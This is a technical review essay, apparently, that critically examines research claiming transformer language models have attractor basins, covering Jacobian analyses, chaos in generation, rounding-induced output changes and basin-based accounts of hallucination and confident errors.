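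About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so the layer rotates a disturbance as well as stretching or shrinking it. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that trained transformers pass information on through rotations. However, about 99 per cent of the eigenvalues of a matrix of independent random numbers of this size would also come in complex pairs, so the percentage alone is not evidence of anything learned.

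A layer's depth made more difference to its non-normality. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how much of a matrix's size its eigenvalues don't account for, on a scale where a normal matrix scores 0 and the matrix A scores 0.99. In Llama, this figure fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, because late layers add less to the residual stream relative to what they pass on unchanged. What they add is still strongly non-normal.

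To follow disturbances through the whole network, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together and computed the product's effective rank. This number says how many directions share the stretching. Each singular value σ_i gets a share p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j², and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

A matrix that stretches ten directions equally and maps the rest to zero has an effective rank of 10. A has an effective rank of 1.001 because nearly all of its stretching is in one direction.

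Llama's last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, but all its layers combined had an effective rank of 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. For Gemma's combined layers, it was 5.9 out of 2,560. The effective rank of OLMo's combined layers fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. The true fall may be larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values and so could not have given an untrained figure above 512.

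### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes this bottleneck. Any square matrix can be written as Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ contains the eigenvalues, N is the non-normal part, and Q is a change of coordinates that preserves lengths. In A, the non-normal part is the 5 in the corner. Without it, A halves every disturbance, and its effective rank rises from 1.001 to 2.

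They scaled N up and down in every layer while keeping the eigenvalues the same. As controls, they replaced N with random numbers of the same total size, or replaced Q with a random change of coordinates.

| Effective rank of all layers combined | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| Non-normal part removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| Non-normal part doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
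| Non-normal part replaced by random numbers | 216 | 349 | Not reported |
| Coordinates replaced at random | 16.5 | 305 | Not reported |

The trained values differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a separate calculation. Scaling N made almost no difference in the untrained OLMo.

The bottleneck evidently depends on the structure of the non-normal part, since random numbers of the same size widen the bottleneck. The eigenvalues also matter, because an effective rank of 45 out of 4,096 is still small. Fernando and Guitchounts altered the matrices but did not run the altered layers as a language model, so the experiment does not show that any answer depends on non-normality.

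They computed the Jacobians by passing each token's state through a layer on its own, with no earlier tokens available to attention. The Jacobians therefore leave out how a disturbance can spread to other positions through attention and how a layer's response depends on the surrounding text. The average Jacobian may also not describe any individual text. If a layer multiplies a disturbance by 2 on one text and by −2 on another, the average is 0.

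### Between attraction and chaos

Effective rank measures how unevenly a network scales disturbances in different directions, so a value of about 7 does not by itself mean that disturbances shrink. Multiplying A by 0.01 would make it shrink every disturbance without changing its effective rank. Telling whether any disturbance grows requires the exponent or the largest singular value. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the non-normal parts increased the overall size of the combined Jacobian by several orders of magnitude, so the network appears to strongly amplify disturbances in a few directions, while those in most directions have little effect by the final layer.

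This could explain why random pushes so often seem harmless. If exactly seven directions mattered, a random push in 4,096 dimensions would have only about 4 per cent of its length along them. Most of the push would have no effect on the final state, although a push of the same size along one of the seven could change it greatly.

A network with a handful of amplified directions magnifies some errors while suppressing most, so it does not simply pull states towards an attractor. It is not necessarily chaotic either, because chaos requires growth that continues indefinitely while the states stay within bounds, and a pass through the layers ends after 32 steps.

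### Sensitivity at decision boundaries

Expansion would be more specific evidence of basins if it occurred at the boundaries between answers. Storm, Linander and colleagues mapped the largest exponent over the inputs of small classifiers in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023). In their simplest task, the inputs were points on a plane and a circle separated the two classes. The exponent was highest along the circle, and in deep networks the direction of greatest stretching ran straight across it. Storm and colleagues describe this as two basins of attraction separated by a ridge.

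A network with 16 hidden layers that classified handwritten digits gave similar results. The exponent was very small or negative for typical examples of each digit, and the network made more errors and less certain predictions on inputs with higher exponents. When Storm and colleagues gradually changed a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and then fell.

However, the ridges faded as Storm and colleagues made the layers wider, even though the wider networks classified the points just as well. A network can therefore have a sharp decision boundary without a ridge.

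Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when a ridge must appear. They considered equally likely classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, and a classifier that training has made as good as possible. With two classes, the answer depends on where in the network one measures. Let r be the distance from the boundary, p the probability of one class, and α a number that is larger when the classes are better separated. If training uses cross-entropy, the standard objective for language models, the logit is αr. Its slope is α everywhere, so there is no ridge. The probability has a slope of

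α p(1 − p)

which is 0.25α at the boundary, where p is 0.5, but only about 0.01α where p is 0.99. The ridge appears when the network converts its scores into probabilities. It reflects a tie between the classes, and no layer needs to have pushed the states apart.

Hidden layers do not always show a ridge of expansion at the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy and compared each test point with the nearest point on the boundary. In 19.2 per cent of cases, the hidden layers expanded disturbances more at the test point than at the boundary. A training objective designed to concentrate expansion at the boundary reduced this share to 0.12 per cent. With three classes, the exponent measured at the class probabilities can even have a local minimum at a boundary, which happens when the two leading classes each have a probability between 33.3 and 37.9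 per cent. A language model selects from tens of thousands of tokens, so there is little reason to expect a peak at every boundary between them.

Different kinds of boundary can produce a ridge in the largest exponent. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) examined networks with continuous depth. At one decision boundary, nearby states moved apart in all directions. At another, they moved apart across the boundary but closer together along it, as they do near the saddles that separate basins in recurrent networks. The largest exponent had a ridge at both boundaries, and only the smaller exponent distinguished them.

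### Directional convergence in vision transformers

Vision transformers offer the best evidence that a network's successive layers can resemble a single map applied repeatedly. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, which represents an image with tokens for its patches and one token that summarises the whole image. They trained a copy with two distinct blocks, each applied several times, to reproduce the hidden states of every layer. This copy reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a copy with three blocks reached 83.0 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the original.

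This weakens the objection that every layer follows a different rule, at least for this model. The objection still partly stands because the copy also received the number of the current layer, which let its rule change with depth. Jacobs and colleagues also found that untrained vision transformers were easier to copy than trained ones, so the similarity between layers comes partly from the architecture.

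The hidden states grew longer from layer to layer. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out attractors in the ordinary sense, so they looked only at the direction of each state. It moved steadily closer to its final direction, and the paths for 1,000 images from five classes ended in compact regions that depended on the class. This is weak evidence of attraction. The similarity between a state and its final value has to reach 1 at the last layer, and it will rise smoothly in any network that changes its states gradually. The compact regions are also to be expected, because a good classifier has to group images by class.

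Jacobs and colleagues also gave the states a small push and found that the average path bent back towards the undisturbed one. According to the main text, later pushes to patch tokens had smaller effects on the final direction, although a figure caption could be read the other way. Finite-time attraction predicts that later pushes have larger effects, but the growth of the states could explain the smaller ones. Later pushes to the summary token did have larger effects, which fits attraction, but they attribute this to the token gathering information from the whole image near the end.

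Finally, they fitted a single linear map to the average path through the layers. They interpret its eigenvalues, which were just below 1 in absolute value, as a sign of weak contraction. But a fitted map differs from a Jacobian, as Kayal and Dashti (2026) explain in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*. A Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes near one state, whereas a fitted map describes how states move on average across many inputs. For example, when tanh(2x) acts on states already at its attractors, 0.9575 and −0.9575, the states don't move, so a line fitted to them has a slope of 1. But the slope of tanh(2x) at each attractor is 0.17, so small disturbances there shrink quickly.

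A fitted map can also look accurate just because consecutive states are similar. On five subjects in Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti's map predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 19 per cent. Assuming that the state did not change gave an error of 24.5 per cent.

### Chaos in chain-of-thought generation

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They studied changes from layer to layer separately from changes during generation, which they measured by tracking the newest token's state at a fixed layer.

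A tiny disturbance grew quickly in the early layers, stayed roughly the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last few. Both the attention steps and the MLPs could stretch disturbances at every layer, while normalisation counteracted the growth. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push. If the layers suppressed all noise below some threshold, as the theory behind activation plateaus suggests, small pushes should have had disproportionately small effects. But these pushes were far smaller than the ones that reveal plateaus, so the two results may apply to different ranges of push size.

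Jaca and colleagues studied generation by adding tiny random numbers to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and then letting the model write with deterministic decoding. About 90 per cent of the pairs of runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when the runs later chose different tokens.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distances, but most fits were poor because the jumps dominated, so they instead counted the tokens before the first difference. This count is a good measure of sensitivity, but a system can be sensitive in this way without being chaotic. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for example, sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, but it is not chaotic. Choosing the highest-scoring token creates the same kind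 of jump, after which the two runs continue from different texts.

Their other evidence comes from the shape of the trajectories. In the last layer, the hidden states often returned close to earlier ones for short stretches, as trajectories do in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The states also seemed to occupy far fewer than the 1,536 available dimensions. Text that returns to the same topic would also produce some of this structure, and Jaca and colleagues traced one regular pattern to repeated formats such as lists.

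Their most informative experiment restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, the altered prompt could leave the window while the two runs were still generating the same tokens, in which case they never diverged. With large windows, the runs diverged after a delay. The disturbance therefore persists because tokens keep attending to the altered prompt. For any account of basins in generation, the relevant state is the model's whole working context, not just the hidden state of the newest token.

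### Answers that change with rounding

Computers also introduce tiny disturbances, because they store numbers with limited precision and almost every calculation involves some rounding. BF16, a common format for running language models, keeps only two or three significant digits. FP16 keeps slightly more, and FP32 keeps about seven. The rounding errors also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes with the hardware and with how many prompts the chip processes together.

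Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how often these errors change the output. They ran four models with deterministic decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced different texts under at least two of the combinations for more than 90 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. However, each problem in that set is worth more than 3 points, and the standard deviation on MATH500 was only about 1 point.

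*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different texts with the two formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. In most models outside the Qwen family, the texts typically first differed after 34 to 50 tokens.

Many of these differences change the wording but not the answer. TinyLlama-1.1B wrote identical texts for 41 of 100 school mathematics problems but reached the same final answer on 58. Of Qwen2.5-3B's programs, 26 per cent were identical, while 98 per cent gave the same test result. On mathematics, however, 19 of Qwen2.5-3B's 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its overall accuracy differed by just one percentage point.

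The changes occur mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run gave each about 46.6 per cent and produced "have". The gap of nearly six percentage points in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the logits, which is exactly one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32. The two scores may therefore have been as close as the format allows without being equal.

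Du and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits at the first token that differed. In TinyLlama, the gap was exactly zero for 30 of the 59 mathematics prompts whose outputs diverged. For matched prompts whose outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. They also give the exact condition for the top token to change. If another token's logit is 0.05 lower, rounding must raise it by more than 0.05 relative to the top token's logit.

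A near tie between the scores of two answers explains these changes without any theory of basins. It doesn't rule basins out, because the scores would also be almost equal at a basin boundary. Near a boundary, however, the layers should also magnify the rounding error, so the hidden states of the two runs should be further apart where the token changes than where it stays the same.

Du and colleagues found no such difference in TinyLlama. The error that built up over its 22 layers was about the same size for both groups of prompts, even along the direction that determines which of the top two tokens ranks higher. This is evidence against basin boundaries as the explanation for these changes, although the test covered only one small model and very small disturbances.

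Errors in the layers still contribute to differences between texts. When Du and colleagues recomputed only the final logits in FP32, and only at near ties, the share of identical texts rose from 41 to 63 per cent. Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 raised it to 88 per cent. But an error of ordinary size can change the token when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

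## Experiments on stored facts and concepts

To test whether every stored fact has its own basin, researchers need to know which facts a network has stored, but they can only estimate this when the training data is ordinary text. In the most controlled test of the attractor account so far, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to a language model.

### Teaching a model 1,600 codes

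The researchers assigned a random five-digit code to each of 1,600 made-up entities, with names such as E000836. They then taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen weights. One type of adapter changed only the query and key weights, which determine how strongly each token attends to others. A second changed only the value weights, which determine what information attention passes between tokens. A third changed only the MLPs, and a fourth changed all of these.

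One group of adapters was trained on a single wording of the question. The table shows how often these adapters recalled a stored code, how often they copied a code from the prompt, and what they did when the prompt gave a trained entity a different code from the stored one.

| Adapter placement | Recalls stored code | Copies code from prompt | Conflict: prompt's code | Conflict: neither code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
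| Query-key | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Value | 100% | 92% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| MLP | 100% | 39% | 59% | 41% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 40.5% | 59.5% |

Without an adapter, the model copied codes from the prompt more than 99 per cent of the time. The MLP adapter damaged this ability far more than the query-key adapter did, but it learned the codes in about a quarter of the training steps. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model stores associations mainly in its MLPs. MLP adapters have more trainable parameters, which may partly explain why they learned faster.

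In recall tests after this training, every adapter scored 100 per cent on the trained question but 0 per cent when the researchers changed the word order, turned the question into an unfinished sentence or gave only the entity's name.

Training with 53 wordings fixed this. An MLP adapter trained this way recalled 100 per cent of the stored codes, even with new wordings. But it read 0 per cent of the codes supplied in the prompt, so the model had become reliable at recall by losing the ability to use new information.

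### Competing basins

Liang and colleagues use basin competition to explain the errors a model makes when its prompt conflicts with a stored fact. In their account, information in the prompt keeps the hidden state from converging on that fact. Accuracy in their conflict test fell from about 77 per cent to near chance, but output entropy stayed flat, so the model appeared no less confident.

The stored code may plausibly compete with the code in the prompt, but the model should then output the stored code at least sometimes. With the adapters trained on one wording, it never did. The MLP adapter tended to copy four digits from the prompt and get the fifth wrong, for example writing 98259 instead of 98255. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a stored basin capturing the state late. But the wrong digit was often a 9, and a pull towards the stored codes would not favour any particular digit,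 because those codes are random.

They also measured whether the hidden state under conflict was closer to the state for the stored code or to the state for the prompt's code. With the 53-wording adapter, it was much closer to the stored code's state in the late layers, at all five digits. But the comparison is biased, because they computed the reference state for the prompt's code with the adapter off and the other two states with it on. The stored code's reference state needs the adapter because the original model doesn't know the codes. Those two states may be close only because they share the adapter's effects.

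In a separate set of 50 conflict queries, the nearest stored state belonged to the entity in the question 96 per cent of the time, but the model answered only 32 per cent of the queries correctly. Closeness to the right stored state therefore did not determine the answer. Liang and colleagues argue that the conflict develops over the five digits, so a measurement at the first digit should miss it. That is reasonable, but it means the basin a state appears to occupy at the first digit does not predict the outcome.

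### How much noise a stored fact survives

To estimate the width of the basins, Liang and colleagues added random noise to the input tokens' vectors and checked whether the model still recalled the codes. They tested 30 entities, with 10 samples of noise at each strength. The 53-wording MLP adapter made no errors when the noise was 0.5 per cent of a typical vector's length. Its error rate rose to about 6 per cent with 1 per cent noise and almost 100 per cent with 2 per cent noise. The one-wording adapter failed 91 per cent of the time with 1 per cent noise.

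These tolerances are larger than they look because, according to the formula given, the percentage applies to each of a vector's 2,048 numbers separately. Noise equal to 0.5 per cent of the vector's length in every number adds up to a disturbance about 23 per cent as long as the vector, and 1 per cent adds up to about 45 per cent.

Varied training therefore made recall more robust. But the test measured only the output, so it cannot distinguish a basin from an activation plateau.

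The meaning of basin depth is also unsettled. Liang and colleagues call the basins of the 53-wording adapter "deep" because they resist a conflicting prompt, but elsewhere call them "shallower" because the top digit leads by a smaller logit gap (about 17, compared with 21). These are different properties, and neither measures how strongly the network pulls a state back.

### Distance to the nearest stored state

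Liang and colleagues attribute hallucination to a second failure, basin absence. They argue that the output layer can produce a confident answer even though the hidden state has not settled.

To detect absence, they average the final-layer hidden states for each trained entity over several wordings and call the result m_i, the entity's basin centre. The geometric margin of a query x, whose hidden state just before the first digit is h(x), is the distance to the nearest centre:

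δ(x) = min_i ‖h(x) − m_i‖

A small margin means the state resembles a stored entity's state. They tested this measure on 450 queries with the 53-wording MLP adapter.

| Query | Number | Correct | Mean entropy | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entity, trained wording | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
| Trained entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Trained entity, conflicting code in prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
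| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| Unknown entity, code in prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

Over all the queries, the margin separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. To catch every hallucination, a monitor using an entropy threshold would have to reject 99.5 per cent of correct answers, while one using a margin threshold would reject none. The entropy threshold would have to be that strict because about 13 per cent of the hallucinations had almost no entropy.

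The low margin for new wordings is the best evidence here for attraction. Questions worded in ways the model had never seen produced states close to the right region, as expected if different starting points converge. But Liang and colleagues did not report whether the states for different wordings moved closer together from layer to layer.

In the comparison with unknown entities, the correct answers are also exactly the ones that were in the training data, so the margin could be measuring familiarity. The training may have encouraged this, but Liang and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They state in one appendix that no examples taught the model to refuse a question, and in the next that they included 1,000 refusals for unknown entities. Such refusals would teach a network to represent known and unknown entities differently, whether or not it had basins.

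The adapters trained on one wording pose a more serious problem. With 1,600 entities, the MLP version recalled every code, but its margin separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of only 0.434, slightly worse than chance. Liang and colleagues respond that varied wording forces the network to build distinct basins, while a network trained on one wording can memorise in other ways. If so, a model can store and recall facts perfectly without the geometry they call a basin.

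The geometry also changes with depth, and the states are grouped most clearly before the final layers. In a related adapter, the margin became informative around layer 24 and separated known from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but its AUROC fell to 0.725 at the last of the 36 layers. Liang and colleagues attribute the fall to the final layers converting the state into a prediction.

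### Distance without dynamics

Other researchers use the distance to a centre without assuming that the centre attracts hidden states. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a standard uncertainty score of this type, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state lies from the average training state.

Distance to an attractor can also be misleading when the basins are real. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) examined a type of recurrent network whose memories are known attractors. Each basin had a compact "head" around the attractor and thin "tentacles" that wound between those of other basins, so a state far from the head did not reliably settle into the nearest attractor.

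The test on ordinary factual questions has another flaw, because Liang and colleagues built the centres only from questions that the model answered correctly. The original model, without an adapter, correctly answered 149 of the 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. Each of those 149 answers had a centre made from its own question, and none of the wrong answers did. The margin had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in this test, and Liang and colleagues took this as proof that the geometry does not come from fine-tuning.

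Including the tested wording among the three averaged to make its centre could produce a perfect score even if the hidden states were pure noise. The tested wording's state would lie about 29 per cent closer to that centre than an unrelated state would, and random distances vary so little in 2,048 dimensions that this difference would separate the two groups completely. The AUROC of 1.000 is therefore not evidence that different wordings of a question produce similar states. They probably do, however, because right answers in the real data were 49 per cent closer than wrong ones, which is more than the 29 per cent expected from noise.

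Liang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they applied the centres for capitals to the questions about languages and continents. The AUROC was 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages, which means that wrong answers about languages were usually closer to a centre than right ones. Their explanation is that capitals and languages occupy different regions of the hidden-state space. They also trained a small network on the capitals to predict the margin from the hidden state. Its AUROC was 1.000 on languages, the same as entropy's, and 0.620 on continents, compared with 0.512 for entropy. This suggests that hidden states contain some general information about whether the model has learned an answer, but it's weak evidence that the information concerns basins.

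Wrong answers about familiar subjects are harder to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 factual queries to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention from the subject of each query to see whether a wrong answer depended on it. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the city is strongly associated with him. In Llama, existing detection methods separated these subject-dependent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. The hidden states for subject-dependent errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers.

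Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether it is true. The lack of a basin could therefore explain, at most, errors about unfamiliar subjects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit after testing 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They suggest that a model may produce a misconception from a well-formed but misleading basin.

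### Where unknown entities end up

The results on unknown entities do not fit well with the idea that such queries have no basin. Of the 60 queries, 31 ended up in another entity's basin and 29 wandered without settling. The 31 produced more confident answers, with a mean entropy of 0.16 compared with 0.44 for the others.

Liang and colleagues use "basin absence" to mean that the queried entity has no basin of its own, so another basin can still capture the state. But their summary of hallucination as a state that "drifts freely" describes only about half of these cases. In the other half, the model resembles a Hopfield network that receives an unfamiliar pattern and settles on a stored one.

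A different analysis found much less capture. At the first digit, only 9 of 100 hallucinations showed signs of moving towards a stored entity. Even these were about 120 units from the nearest centre, compared with 134 for the others and 22 for correct recall. Liang and colleagues reply that the first digit shows only the start of capture and that the growing code would pull the state closer. Confirming this would require measurements at later digits.

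The model's invented codes can also be used to test whether a basin determines the answer. If it does, a query captured by E001050 should produce E001050's code. When an invented code matched a stored one, it belonged to the nearest entity only about 16 per cent of the time. This is far above the 1 in 1,600 expected from random matching, so proximity seems to matter a little. Liang and colleagues attribute the other 84 per cent to an output bias towards trained codes, wherever the hidden state lies.

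Such a bias is a good explanation of the wrong codes. When the adapter that changed every component was trained on one wording, 31 per cent of the answers about unknown entities exactly matched a stored code. With eight times the rank (a measure of the adapter's capacity), 80.5 per cent did. Random guessing would give less than 2 per cent. But an output bias does not require attraction, so the more errors it explains, the fewer are left for basins to explain.

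### Splitting the Jacobian

Liang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism that could create basins. They split each layer's Jacobian into contributions from its components and assigned each a role. On their account, the query and key weights select a source of information, the MLPs shape the basins, and the value and output weights of attention move the state towards a stored pattern.

The last claim rests on symmetry. For the newest token, they write the value contribution as

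J = Σ a_h W_O^h W_V^h

where a_h is how much head h attends from that token to itself, and W_O^h and W_V^h are the head's output and value weights. If J is symmetric, its effect on the state follows the slope of a quadratic energy function, which recalls the symmetric connections of a Hopfield network. At layer 15, the symmetry score was 0.64, compared with 0.02 when they weighted all heads equally. One head, with an attention weight of 0.81, accounted for much of this. The score peaked in the middle layers of models from five families.

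Symmetry does not imply attraction, however. J is symmetric whether a layer adds half of the state to itself or subtracts half, but adding makes every distance grow by 50 per cent and subtracting halves it. A quadratic energy cannot have two separate minima, so several basins would have to come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Pham points out that basins do not require symmetry either.

In Liang and colleagues' test, the energy predicted retrieval poorly. It separated known from unknown entities best at layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.868, before any basin geometry had appeared. At layer 29, where the margin separated them perfectly, the energy's AUROC was only 0.651. They regard the early signal as a side effect of the adapter and report the test as a negative result.

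### A scaling law for confident errors

The broadest claim in the study is that larger models make fewer errors but a greater share of those errors are confident. Defining a confident answer as one with an entropy below 0.1, Liang and colleagues propose that the confident share of wrong answers is

C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

where Δ̄ is the average gap between the top two logits on wrong answers and c is a constant. They tested 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions. The formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variation across 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

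Entropy falls below 0.1 when the gap exceeds about 5. The gaps on wrong answers roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share above 5 is about exp(−5/Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the mean gap. For Qwen2.5-14B on one benchmark, Δ̄ was 3.01, which predicts that 19 per cent of its errors would be confident. The measured share was about 20 per cent. For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, the predicted and measured shares were both about 0.3 per cent.

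The law relates two measures of output confidence. The argument for it doesn't involve hidden states or basins, so it would hold equally well if language models had no attractors. The finding that confident errors become more common as models get larger still matters for monitoring, although model families differ a lot. On the same benchmark, 20.2 per cent of Mistral 7B's errors were confident, compared with 6.4 per cent for the larger Falcon3-10B.

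The claim that the margin improves with scale has less support, because it rests on small artificial networks with 16 to 256 units per layer. In the trained language models, Liang and colleagues instead used linear classifiers, which detected confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy. They acknowledge that using margins in open-ended settings needs further study and that computing centres at scale is unsolved.

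### Concepts as attractors

Chytas and Singh apply the attractor idea to whole subjects, such as a programming language or the world of a novel. They treat the layers as an iterated function system, a set of contracting maps applied one after another.

The earlier objections to contraction at every layer also apply here, and the measured Jacobians are evidence against it. If every layer contracted, the representations of different subjects could stay apart only if the layers acted as different maps on different subjects, but every prompt passes through the same layers in the same order.

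Chytas and Singh locate an attractor by averaging the hidden states of prompts on one subject at a single layer. They choose the layer where the averages for different subjects are furthest apart relative to the spread of states around each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for solutions in the same programming language clustered at layer 19, and those for ten different instructions about the same passage clustered at layer 16. Similar clusters appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though the layers differed between models.

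They then used these averages to change what models write. To reduce toxicity, they subtracted the average state for toxic text from every token's state at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, slightly below the 39.5 of an earlier method that needs paired examples. However, the new text overlapped less with the reference text (61.3 compared with 66.0).

In other experiments, switching from one language's average state to another's made Llama translate code without being asked to. Disturbing the average state for a sample produced more useful synthetic training data than raising the temperature. A small Qwen model trained on the resulting questions scored 69.3 per cent on a reading test, compared with 64.2 per cent when trained on data from ordinary sampling. Another language model judged facts generated about 35 famous people to be about 20 percentage points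 more accurate.

These methods are useful, but their success is weak evidence that the averages are attractors. Chytas and Singh describe the intervention as adding a term λ(y − x) to the dynamics, where x is the current state and y the target. That term pulls the state towards y whether or not the state would have moved there without it. In practice they add or subtract the average, which can change the output of any network whose later layers respond to that direction.

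An arithmetic experiment shows that an average may not be a good target. Chytas and Singh added the average state for "subtract 2" to prompts containing only a three-digit number. The model subtracted correctly 43 per cent of the time when the average came from three-digit examples, and 19 per cent when it came from examples of all lengths. They suggest that a broad average can land at a point that doesn't correspond to any attractor. The same problem could affect any basin centre defined as an average.

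### Why clustering is not attraction

States can form clusters without being drawn together. For example, the states for two subjects might be points on a plane, with a first coordinate of 0.1 for one subject and −0.1 for the other, and a second coordinate that varies freely between −1 and 1 for both. The two groups are hard to tell apart at first. A layer that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, applied twice, moves the first coordinates to 10 and −10. The groups are now two obvious clusters, but points on the same subject are no closer together than before. Applying the layer twice also makes a small error in the first coordinate a hundred times larger.

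Measures of clustering can miss this distinction. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, took the average distance between prompts in different categories and subtracted the average distance within a category. In the example above, this number rises from almost 0 to about 19 even though the distances within each group stay the same. Before measuring distances, they also scaled every state to unit length. This would make the points in each group appear to converge, because the growing first coordinate makes them all point in nearly the same direction.

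Pandey and colleagues' index rose in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, peaking between 0.41 and 0.58. It stayed near 0 when they shuffled the category labels, so the labels capture something real about the states. The category test used only 30 prompts, about animals, vehicles and emotions, and the caption of another figure refers to "mock data", so the numbers need replication. The researchers call the pattern "attractor-like" but stress that their findings are observational.

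Clustering is also too common to be evidence of a special mechanism. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) tested whether paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent's identity would cluster in a model's hidden states. They did, but paraphrases of a control document about a financial analyst also clustered, less tightly. The study concludes that any coherent document probably forms a cluster with its paraphrases.

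Pushing a state towards a rival cluster would show whether the state is in a basin or only in a cluster. If it is in a basin, later layers should shrink the gap between the pushed state and the original. In the example of the two subjects, the gap would grow at every layer, even though the clusters look as clean as basins would.

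## Sampling and patching experiments on wrong answers

If a wrong answer occupies a basin, a hidden state should tend to stay with that answer even when something pushes it towards the right one. Akarlar tested this on prompts that a small model sometimes completes correctly and sometimes not, by moving hidden states between correct and incorrect runs. Corrupting a right answer this way was far easier than correcting a wrong one. Akarlar took this as evidence that hallucination is a deep basin, but the experiment lacks the baseline needed for that comparison.

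### Sampling one prompt many times

Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts, 20 times each. Of these prompts, 14 asked for facts, 14 began from a false premise, 22 mentioned something that doesn't exist, and 11 involved common misconceptions, chained facts or arithmetic. A completion counted as correct or hallucinated if it contained listed phrases, and as neither if it contained none of them.

Akarlar calls a prompt bifurcating if the model completed it correctly at least twice and hallucinated at least twice. Twenty-seven prompts met this definition. The model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times and wrongly 17 times, usually by naming Yangon, the former capital. According to the published counts for each prompt, 12 of the 14 false-premise prompts bifurcated. Akarlar's summary table gives 13, but its rows add up to 28 prompts instead of 27.

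Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is better than comparing different prompts, whose hidden states might differ only because their subjects do. But the cut-off is loose, because a prompt with a 5 per cent chance of a correct completion would still produce two or more in about a quarter of such experiments. Akarlar acknowledges that prompts vary along a continuum.

For most of the bifurcating prompts, Akarlar then compared the next-token probabilities of correct and hallucinated runs using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was zero before the first generated token and between 0.12 and 19.25 right after it, exceeding Akarlar's threshold of 0.5 in 23 of 25 prompts. The hidden states also moved apart, starting in the upper layers, and did not come back together.

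Akarlar describes this as early commitment to a trajectory. But runs that sampled different first tokens must differ afterwards, because the model is now processing different text. The same would happen with a lookup table that listed the next-token probabilities for every possible text, even though it has no hidden states that could converge on anything. Two runs would have identical probabilities until they drew different tokens, and different ones from then on. The suddenness of the split isn't informative either, because two tokens are either the same or different. Akarlar concedes that the method measures the consequences of the fork and not its mechanism.

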